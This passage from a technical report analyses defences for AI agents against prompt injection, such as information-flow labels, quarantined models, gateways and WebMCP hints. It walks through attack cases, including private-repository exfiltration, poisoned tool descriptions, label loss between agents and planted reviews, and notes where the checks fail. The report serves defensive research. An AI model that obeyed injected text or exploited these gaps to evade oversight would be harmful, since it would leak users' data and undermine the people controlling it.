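As written, the policy returns "deny" only if it can't complete the comparison. The lookup in step 2 is an advantage over fixed rules, because a message that is fine in a channel with two members may be a leak in one with fifty.

The scheme works alongside existing software but isn't yet a standard. The key in Microsoft's example differs from the plain `ifc` in the code GitHub merged in May, and Microsoft plans to work with the MCP community on a common proposal. A host also needs to check whose policies it accepts, since a malicious server could publish one that allows everything.

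### Gateways for servers that send no labels

Most servers don't label anything, so Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels and policies for them. It supports selected tools in Work IQ, Microsoft's own servers for mail, chat and other office data. To cover another server, someone has to write a schema for each tool's structured results and a function that works out a result's labels from the call, and either write a policy for the tool or choose a built-in one.

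That is a lot of work for a server with fifty tools. Apart from coverage, the benefit is that whoever runs the gateway sets the labels, so a server can't label its own output harmless.

Microsoft also suggests a less laborious method that uses MCP's existing annotations. A gateway could always allow tools marked read-only and closed-world, allow read-only tools that reach the outside world (open-world tools) only when all their arguments are public, and refer calls to destructive tools to the user. It could label the results of open-world tools as untrusted and the results of tools that require a login as private. However, this method again depends on hints that many servers leave out or get wrong.

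*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, proposes a simpler gateway called SAMOS, which labels tools rather than data. A developer or administrator labels each tool with the confidentiality, high or low, of the sources it reads from and of the destinations it writes to. Optional fields list the network addresses, folders and programs the tool needs. The gateway keeps one confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call.

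The thesis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack. The agent lists the issues of a public repository, which sets the session to low. When it tries to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the call. Microsoft's system would let the agent open the private file but block the public pull request afterwards. SAMOS stops the attack earlier, but it also blocks harmless work, such as checking a public bug report against private code and telling only the user.

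The example also shows the limits of labelling tools. GitHub's tool for reading files opens both public and private repositories, so no fixed label is right for it. Ntousakis suggests either splitting the tool in two or having it return the confidentiality of what it read. The second option would label the data rather than the tool. SAMOS also has no integrity label. A stranger's email in a private mailbox would count as highly confidential, but the session's level wouldn't show that a stranger wrote it. The thesis reports only this case study and no benchmark, so it doesn't show how often SAMOS would interrupt ordinary work.

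### Two prototypes and their gaps

GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support for label tracking, which users have to switch on. It keeps one label for the whole context, updates it after every tool result and attaches it to every tool call. It enforces policies only for selected tools of GitHub's own MCP server and doesn't yet support other servers. If a user also connects a mail server, the labels don't protect the use of that server's tools.

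The second prototype is part of Microsoft Agent Framework, a library for building agents. It is named FIDES, after the design in the 2025 paper, and is also experimental. Microsoft's documentation describes only a Python version. Developers can block a tool from running after the agent has read untrusted text, or set the highest confidentiality level of the data it may send out. When a call violates these rules, the framework can block it or request approval. In a third mode, the framework only tracks the labels, so developers can see what it would have blocked before they turn on enforcement.

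The documentation's main example is an agent that sorts GitHub issues. The agent reads a stranger's issue, which makes its context untrusted, and then a private file, which makes the context private as well. The tool for posting comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the agent from posting a comment. The tool for changing files doesn't accept untrusted contexts, so the framework would also block an attempt to change a file. Both blocks apply even if the model followed malicious instructions in the issue.

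Developers forget labels, so the defaults for unlabelled results matter a great deal. According to Microsoft's documentation, the framework treats a content item without a label as trusted and public, which suits data that the developer controls, and treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted and public. Microsoft says that a tool the developer forgot to label therefore fails closed, but this is true only of integrity. If the unlabelled tool returns salaries, the framework treats them as public and lets the agent post them.

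### How one email marks a whole session

As under SEP-1913, the session's label can only become more restrictive. Once the agent has opened one untrusted issue, Agent Framework treats the rest of the run as untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes the issue. For example, an assistant that read a newsletter still could not pay an invoice on its own three hours later.

The label has to be this cautious because nobody can reliably trace a model's decision to particular sentences. Costa and colleagues mention research that looks for the messages which actually influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone, but they leave it out of FIDES for simplicity. FIDES instead keeps untrusted text out of the context to begin with. It builds on the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. Suppose a user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague:

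1. The main model calls the mail tool. The host stores the untrusted text in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model has no tools, and its answer goes into another variable.
3. The main model calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the second variable.
4. The host inserts the summary and sends the message.

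The choice of action and recipient came from the user's request, and the main model's context is still trusted. An instruction in one of the emails can't start a tool call, because the only model that read the emails can't call tools. The instruction can still make the summary false or empty. To prevent that, the messaging tool's policy would have to require trusted arguments, which would rule out the task.

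FIDES hides only data that would raise the context's label and passes everything else to the main model as usual. For a list of emails, for example, the main model might receive the dates but get a variable in place of each body.

Some tasks can't work this way because the next step depends on what the text contains. For example, the user may want a calendar entry only if somebody has proposed a meeting. The main model can open the variable to check, but this makes its context untrusted. Or it can send the quarantined model a question that allows only yes or no as an answer. Costa and colleagues add the answer's type to its label and rank types by how much information they can carry. A yes or no carries less than a choice from a fixed list, which carries less than free text. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted source but reject free text. Whoever wrote the text can still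 cause a wrong answer, which is tolerable for a calendar entry but not for deciding whether to release a payment.

### CaMeL

Google DeepMind's CaMeL also uses two models, but it fixes the plan in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a privileged model that reads only the user's request and writes a short Python program containing every tool call. An interpreter runs the program, and a quarantined model handles the untrusted text. A tool's result can decide which branch of the program the interpreter takes, but it can't add a step. FIDES, by contrast, lets the main model read untrusted text and continue with fewer permissions.

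CaMeL attaches more information to each value than a two-part label does. It records where the value came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about which values it accepts. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that this permits finer rules, such as requiring a payment's destination to come from the user, but makes the guarantee depend on someone writing every policy correctly.

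The choice of Python is another weakness. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a purpose-built language. SPA uses one that allows six kinds of step, and a checker follows the labels through the complete plan before any tool runs.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the chat service Slack. It has 97 user tasks and 36 attacks. The table gives their results with GPT-4o, an older model. The percentages are the share of tasks completed when no attack took place.

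| Design | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The checks stop the attacks, and hiding text in variables lets the agent complete some tasks that the checks would otherwise block. Travel is the exception. Most of its tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the checks don't reduce the number of tasks the ordinary agent completes, while FIDES still has to work with variables. Much of the loss in completed tasks came from the model using variables poorly. Without checks, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, but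 only 6.3 points fewer with o1, a model trained to reason before it answers.

SPA's task completion rate fell further. Girrens and Wang report that its label checks cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to zero, but also cut completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0%. Most of the lost tasks required acting on outside data. The checks forbid such actions, including paying a bill based on a stranger's invoice.

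When an action is blocked, the user can approve it so that the task can continue. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares designs by how many AgentDojo tasks they complete without any approval. With o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks this way. The figure rose to 35.5% with label checks, 50.1% with FIDES, and 59.1% with Prudentia, the paper's own design. Prudentia gives the model the labels and policies that apply, so it can plan around them and avoid opening variables it doesn't need.

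By this measure, labels make an agent more independent because it no longer has to ask for approval of actions that the labels show to be safe. The comparison is fair for products that now ask about every action. But anyone who now runs an agent without approvals would have to start approving some actions.

The most recent test uses a current model and covers the shell, the hardest tool to control because a single command can start other programs, read any number of files and contact any server. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) presents a shell that tracks which files and servers each command actually uses, joins their labels and checks the result before any change or message takes effect. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the check is complete. The team ran GPT-6.2 Sol three times on each of 17 office and programming tasks, with Microsoft's gateway module labelling the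 MCP results.

| Defence | Tasks completed with approvals | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approvals | Successful attacks without approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0 of 39 |
| Labels for the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0 of 32 |
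| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0 of 40 |

The attack test was severe because the researchers let the attacker dictate everything the model produced once the planted text reached it. Flowsh's score of zero therefore doesn't depend on the model's training, and most of the success rates published for models would fall sharply under this test. The advantage in approvals is less clear-cut. The unrestricted agent asked for approval of every call it couldn't show to be safe, and an agent without labels has a great many of those.

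Kim and colleagues also sorted the results by the data that each task required. When a task involved only trusted data or only public data, Flowsh completed all 24 runs and never asked for approval. When a task combined untrusted text with confidential data, it completed 21 of 27 runs with approvals and only 6 of 27 without. Labels thus interfere little with most work and cause problems mainly in the combination that the lethal trifecta describes. Much office work involves that combination, including almost anything that uses a mailbox.

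Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the unrestricted agent and used 17% to 55% more tokens. These increases will matter less to most users than the unfinished tasks.

### Who may lower a label

If labels could only become stricter, agents would eventually be unable to do much. Someone has to be able to lower them, and each way of lowering them brings back part of the risk.

In Prudentia, the agent can ask the user to endorse a piece of untrusted text. If the user agrees, the text becomes trusted, so it doesn't make the agent's context untrusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email listing ten things to do, which the user can endorse once instead of approving ten actions separately. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 approvals across the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7%.

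Endorsement is a much bigger decision than it looks, because a user who endorses an email vouches for every sentence in it, including any they skimmed, rather than for a single action they can see. Users also tend to give approval readily. Kim and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that people approve about 93% of the permission requests in its coding agent, and pay less attention as the requests pile up. Endorsement seems reasonable for a short message from a known colleague but reckless for a long web page.

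Prudentia deliberately has no equivalent for confidentiality. Whether a private document may be shared depends on who would receive it and why, so the user approves each disclosure individually and the document stays private. This difference makes sense because a text that has proved harmless stays harmless, but letting one accountant see a salary doesn't make it suitable to share with the whole company.

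Software can lower labels as well. The policy that accepts a yes or no from a quarantined model does this, because it lets the agent act on an untrusted answer. Costa and colleagues also consider relabeling a document as "trusted" after an injection detector has passed it, but caution that this can weaken the guarantee. They understate the problem, because an attacker's text that got past the detector would be labeled trusted and no later check would examine it.

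### When the first label is wrong

All the zeros above depend on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This tests the checks but not the labelling, because a real administrator has to label fields without knowing where attacks will appear.

In one of the banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change the password if a suspicious payment has arrived. FIDES hid the payment's description, which attacks in the benchmark used, but showed the amount and date as trusted. The model classified a payment as suspicious based on its size and changed the password, and no check blocked this. But the sender chooses the amount, so a stranger could influence a security decision through a field labeled as trusted.

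Kim and colleagues likewise set the file labels to suit each task. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and Trampert, 2026) reports no successful attacks on a browser agent that applies the same approach, tested on a closed set of 28 mock websites where every page element was labelled correctly. Labels are less reliable in real use, as GitHub's early mistakes showed. None of the 2026 evaluations measured what happens when a realistic share of the labels is wrong, which is the most important missing measurement for anyone who wants to use such a system.

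### Paths around the labels

A private document can lose its label when an agent copies it into a new file. Flowsh therefore stores labels with the files, so the labels persist between sessions.

Girrens and Wang deal with the same problem in an agent's memory. In their example, an agent saves an invoice on Monday, including a bank account that an attacker supplied, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. SPA keeps the label with the saved invoice and shows the planning model only a description of the stored data. In a version of AgentDojo with several requests in a row, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time, but the checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%.

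Labels can also disappear between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and one coordinated the others. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of the applicants. The coordinator correctly treated the database's contents as untrusted, but it then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. Because the messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, it took a stranger's text from the database as a trusted instruction and also sent the applicants' details to an outside address.

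The remedy is to send untrusted values through a separate channel, so that they reach the second agent as variables that keep their labels. In the team's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the separate channel. The last two averages are close, but the attack with the job applicants worked even though every agent kept its own guarantee. MCP hosts face the same problem whenever a tool is itself an agent.

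Some information can leak even when every label is correct, because FIDES tracks the data an agent sends but not what an observer could infer from its behaviour. If an agent contacts a public website only when a private file mentions a merger, the website's owner can learn about the merger from the visit. The amount of information leaked this way is usually small. Costa and colleagues accept the leak because preventing it would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent has read anything private, which would make the agent useless in practice.

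### The assumption that tools are honest

Ntousakis assumes that tools work correctly and don't leak data. Kolluri and colleagues make the same assumption for Prudentia, FIDES and CaMeL. This is reasonable for GitHub's server or a company's own mail connector, where the danger comes from text written by strangers. But most of the protection is lost with an unknown third-party server, because it can send whatever it receives to someone else, regardless of how the data is labeled.

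Ntousakis partly makes up for this by confining each tool to its declared needs. A calculator that declares no need for the network runs in a container without network access, so it cannot send data out even if it is malicious. This works for servers on the user's machine but not for remote ones.

The larger gap is in tool descriptions, which Costa and colleagues treat as trusted and public, so a poisoned description doesn't change the context's label. In the WhatsApp attack of 2025, the attacker's instructions were in the description of a fact-of-the-day tool. If an agent had read only that description and the user's own messages, and the messages were labelled trusted, its context would still count as trusted. The robust declassification policy would then let the agent send the messages to anyone.

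A host could label third-party tool descriptions as untrusted, but the model reads them at the start of a session, so every session with such a server would be untrusted throughout. SPA has an optional mode that avoids this. The model plans with imaginary tools derived from the user's request, and separate software then matches them to real ones, so no description reaches the planner. Girrens and Wang found that the matching often fails, which makes the task fail too.

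## WebMCP and tools offered by web pages

An MCP user chooses which servers to connect, but with WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, an agent can encounter new third-party tools on every page it opens. The page's developer writes these tools as JavaScript functions, which run inside the page while it is open. The draft specification, *WebMCP*, likens such a page to an MCP server running in the browser. The draft comes from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, which belongs to the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), but it isn't a W3C standard.

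Browser makers are still testing WebMCP. According to an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, as of 5 November 2026 Chrome and Edge had public trials that websites could join, Brave had experimental support, and ChatGPT's desktop application supported the interface. Mozilla and Apple were still discussing their positions. The design also keeps changing. Later that month, Chrome for Developers' *WebMCP API updates* described a new method for Chrome 160.

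### One shop, four trust domains

Suppose a shop's website offers a tool that returns customer reviews, and a visitor asks the browser's agent whether a certain kettle is any good. The agent gets the page's list of tools from the browser and requests a call to `get_reviews`. The browser runs the shop's function in the page, and the function returns the reviews. Four parties have a part in this:

- The shop runs the site. Browsers identify a site by its origin, which is essentially its web address, and encryption lets them verify it. An agent therefore has better evidence of who offers a tool than MCP's unverified server names provide.
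- Other companies supply scripts that the shop includes in its page, for example to count visitors. These scripts run under the shop's origin, so a tool registered by one of them looks like the shop's own. W3C (2026) minutes from April list the protection of tools from such scripts as a topic for discussion.
- Customers wrote the reviews.
- The visitor is signed in, and the tools run with that session. If the shop also offers a tool for cancelling orders, a call to it reaches the shop as the visitor's own request.

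An MCP server can have the same mixture of authors, but it usually needs an access token, which may give less access than the user's full account, while a WebMCP tool can use whatever the visitor's login permits.

A browser's same-origin policy normally stops a script on a shop's page from reading the visitor's mail in another tab, but an agent that works in both tabs can read both. *W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026) warns that prompt injection undermines this protection. It compares the risk to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run on someone else's site, except that ordinary text in a page or tool response may now be enough.

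This problem predates WebMCP. An agent that reads the shop's page directly sees the same reviews, and nothing marks them as written by customers. With a tool, the developer at least has a place to label them as customer-written.

An agent can also pass private data to the page through a tool's arguments. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a W3C slide deck by Victor Huang of Microsoft, cites an example from the project's documentation in which a user buying a dress hasn't given a size, but the agent knows it and fills it in. A site could exploit this by asking for more arguments than it needs and using the answers to recognise visitors.

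### A mark for customers' words

The shop's developer could register the tool like this:

```js
await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "get_reviews",
  description: "Get customer reviews of a product",
  inputSchema: {
    type: "object",
    properties: { product: { type: "string" } },
    required: ["product"]
  },
  annotations: { readOnlyHint: true, untrustedContentHint: true },
  execute: async ({ product }) => loadReviews(product)
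});
```

Chromium (2026), the open-source project behind Chrome, defines `untrustedContentHint` as a hint that a tool's output may contain untrusted content, such as users' posts or third-party data. The developer sets it once for the whole tool. If `get_reviews` also returned the price, the hint would cover the price too, so the shop would do better to return the price from a separate tool.

The hint doesn't cover the tool's name or description, so it doesn't address tool poisoning. It doesn't address confidentiality either. Chrome for Developers' *Imperative API* includes an example tool that returns a customer's order numbers and the status and location of each shipment. That output is private even if it contains no text from strangers. Google's guidance for tool authors, which Chrome for Developers (2026) published in June and updated in September, recommends three hints, none of which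 marks output as private: this one, `readOnlyHint`, and `consequentialHint` for actions such as transferring money.

### What Chrome's guidance asks of agents

A companion guide from Chrome for Developers (2026), also published in June, is for people who build agents. It asks them to mention the hint in the agent's system instructions and to use spotlighting on output that carries it, so that the model treats the text as data. The guide considers delimiters adequate for low risks and recommends Base64 encoding for high ones. An agent that followed all of the guide's advice would handle the kettle reviews roughly as follows:

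1. It measures the result and rejects it if it exceeds a set number of tokens.
2. It scans the reviews with an injection detector. If the detector finds something, the model gets an error message in place of the reviews.
3. It encodes the reviews in Base64. The system instructions permit the model to decode them for reading but not to follow any instructions in them.
4. The model answers the visitor's question.
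5. If the model proposes another tool call, a second model that hasn't read the reviews checks whether the call fits the visitor's request. The agent asks the visitor before it buys anything.

The guide divides such measures into deterministic ones, which work the same way every time, and probabilistic ones, which depend on a model. It lists the instruction about the hint as deterministic, but this overstates the instruction's reliability. A token limit does work every time, whereas the model may fail to follow the instruction.

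In the guide, the hint only changes how the agent presents text to the model. Ordinary code in the agent could also use the hint, for example to require the visitor's approval for any tool that isn't read-only after the model has read marked output. That would resemble Microsoft's label checks, and it would still work if the reviews had fooled the model.

### Limits on length and origin

Chrome for Developers advises tool authors to keep each output under about 1,500 characters and each description under 500, so that tools stay within agents' own limits, which vary. For the shop, 1,500 characters is ten reviews of 150 characters each. Encoding them in Base64 would add about a third, so the model would receive roughly 2,000 characters.

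If the agent rejects results that exceed a length limit, a customer could also post one enormous review to make it discard all the others. The shop can prevent this by shortening each review before returning it.

Two further limits concern origins, and the shop's developer sets the first. Other websites, including those embedded in the page as frames, can't see or call a tool unless the developer lists their origins in the `exposedTo` option. Chrome for Developers warns that even a read-only tool can reveal something about a visitor, for example by returning their favourite products.

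The `exposedTo` list controls which sites may call the tool, but not where the agent goes after reading the reviews. The agent's developer should therefore restrict the agent to origins relevant to the user's task. For example, an agent answering a question about a kettle has no reason to open the visitor's mail. Like Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session, this restriction blocks some legitimate work, such as emailing the best reviews to a friend.

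### The shop that leaves the hint out

Of three shops with the same reviews, one might set the hint, another might forget to, and the third might choose not to.

| Shop | What the agent reads | If the agent spotlights only marked output | If the agent spotlights all output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets the hint | true | The model receives the reviews as untrusted data | The same |
| Forgets it | false, or no value | The reviews look like the shop's own words | The model receives them as untrusted data |
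| Prefers not to set it | false, or no value | The reviews look like the shop's own words | The model receives them as untrusted data |

The agent can't distinguish the last two from each other or from a shop whose tool returns only its own text. The shared browser tests in Searchfox's *WebMCP* show that if a developer sets `readOnlyHint` but omits `untrustedContentHint`, the browser reports the omitted hint as false. The hint has no value only if the tool has no annotations at all. "False" can therefore mean that the developer considered the question or that they never thought about it.

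Forgetting will probably be common. Search Engine Journal observes that the people who add WebMCP to a site will mostly be web and marketing staff, who don't usually read threat models.

The third shop could be malicious and want agents to obey its planted reviews. It could also be an ordinary business. Chrome's guidance describes the hint as a signal that data needs "heightened scrutiny", so a shop may worry that agents will slow down, ask the visitor more questions or give its five-star reviews less weight. These effects would hurt the shop, even though the hint mostly benefits the visitor.

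An agent should therefore assume that unmarked output is untrusted. The Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft sets the hint to false by default, but this determines only what value a program reads, not what an agent should conclude from it. Chrome's guide for agent builders is inconsistent. It recommends spotlighting for output marked with the hint, but its sample system instruction treats everything that WebMCP returns as "strictly untrusted", which is safer. The guide clearly states that agents should assume a tool changes something unless its description or annotations indicate otherwise. A similar sentence about untrusted content would clarify how agents should treat unmarked output.

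An agent that distrusts all output can still use the hint. It could put delimiters around unmarked text and save the more resource-intensive encoding for marked text. A missing hint would then weaken the protection, but it would never give a stranger's words the authority of the shop or the visitor. Agent-browser, a tool that lets agents control a browser, applies the same principle to permissions. According to its documentation, hints from a page can't bypass the host's own controls, and filtering by domain doesn't stop a page from misrepresenting what a tool does.

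### Content and reach

MCP's `openWorldHint` describes a tool's reach, while `untrustedContentHint` describes what comes back. The two can differ for the same tool, as these plausible values for four shop tools show:

| Tool | Output may contain outsiders' text | Tool reaches outside parties |
|---|---|---|
| Get customer reviews | Yes | Arguably no, since the reviews are in the shop's own database |
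| Add a kettle to the basket | No | No |
| Email a gift card | No, it returns only a confirmation | Yes |
| Compare prices at other shops | Yes | Yes |

The WebMCP hint is the better guide for deciding how to treat returned text, since it would mark the reviews even if their database counts as closed. It wouldn't help an agent recognise that the gift-card tool can send data out.

`openWorldHint` defaults to true, which is the cautious value, but `untrustedContentHint` defaults to false. If a developer forgets to set `untrustedContentHint`, text from strangers will look safer than it is.

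In May 2026, the W3C group discussed whether to adopt MCP's hint. According to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), Victor Huang said that the hint made no sense for the web, which is always an open world. Benjamin VanderSloot of Mozilla disagreed, citing a tool that adds an item to a shopping cart. VanderSloot is right about the tool's reach, but Huang's remark explains why a hint about content is more useful on the web, where almost any site may display text that its visitors wrote. The group resolved to identify use cases for hints before deciding.

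### Output injection and the W3C review

The group has known about the risk in returned text since at least late 2025. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2025) records that on 11 December it discussed prompt injection through a tool's description, through its output, and through its input, which targets a model on the site itself. Johann Hofmann of Google wanted to leave input attacks out of the threat model, the formal list of attacks that a design should withstand, but nobody proposed leaving out output injection. Huang estimated that the group had identified 70% to 80% of the threats, and added that agents working across origins would make the problem considerably larger.

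By May 2026 WebMCP still had no written threat model. One member of the group, Dominic Farolino, said it existed "in our heads". The group nevertheless planned an early wide review, in which other W3C groups examine a design for faults. W3C doesn't require this of a community group, but the chair, Anssi Kostiainen, thought WebMCP's potential impact on the web justified it.

W3C minutes show that on 25 June the group resolved to start the review with W3C's Technical Architecture Group and its privacy and security groups. It was also preparing to move WebMCP to a working group, the kind of W3C group that can produce a formal standard. Apple had said in early feedback that the work should leave its current group.

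The review was unfinished when the group met on 20 August. According to W3C minutes from that day, the architecture and privacy groups had not officially responded. The security groups had held two sessions in July, and a draft threat model was by then in circulation. Farolino said security was one of the biggest sticking points, partly because reviewers confused WebMCP with other features and with the mixing of data across tabs. The group decided to ask W3C's accessibility and internationalisation experts for reviews next, and scheduled a meeting in Dublin for 27 October.

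Farolino's distinction fairly describes the interface, since a page can offer tools without any agent carrying data between tabs. But visitors will use WebMCP through agents that may carry data that way. A week before the Dublin meeting, Le Hegaret still listed malicious instructions in tool responses among the risks to web users.
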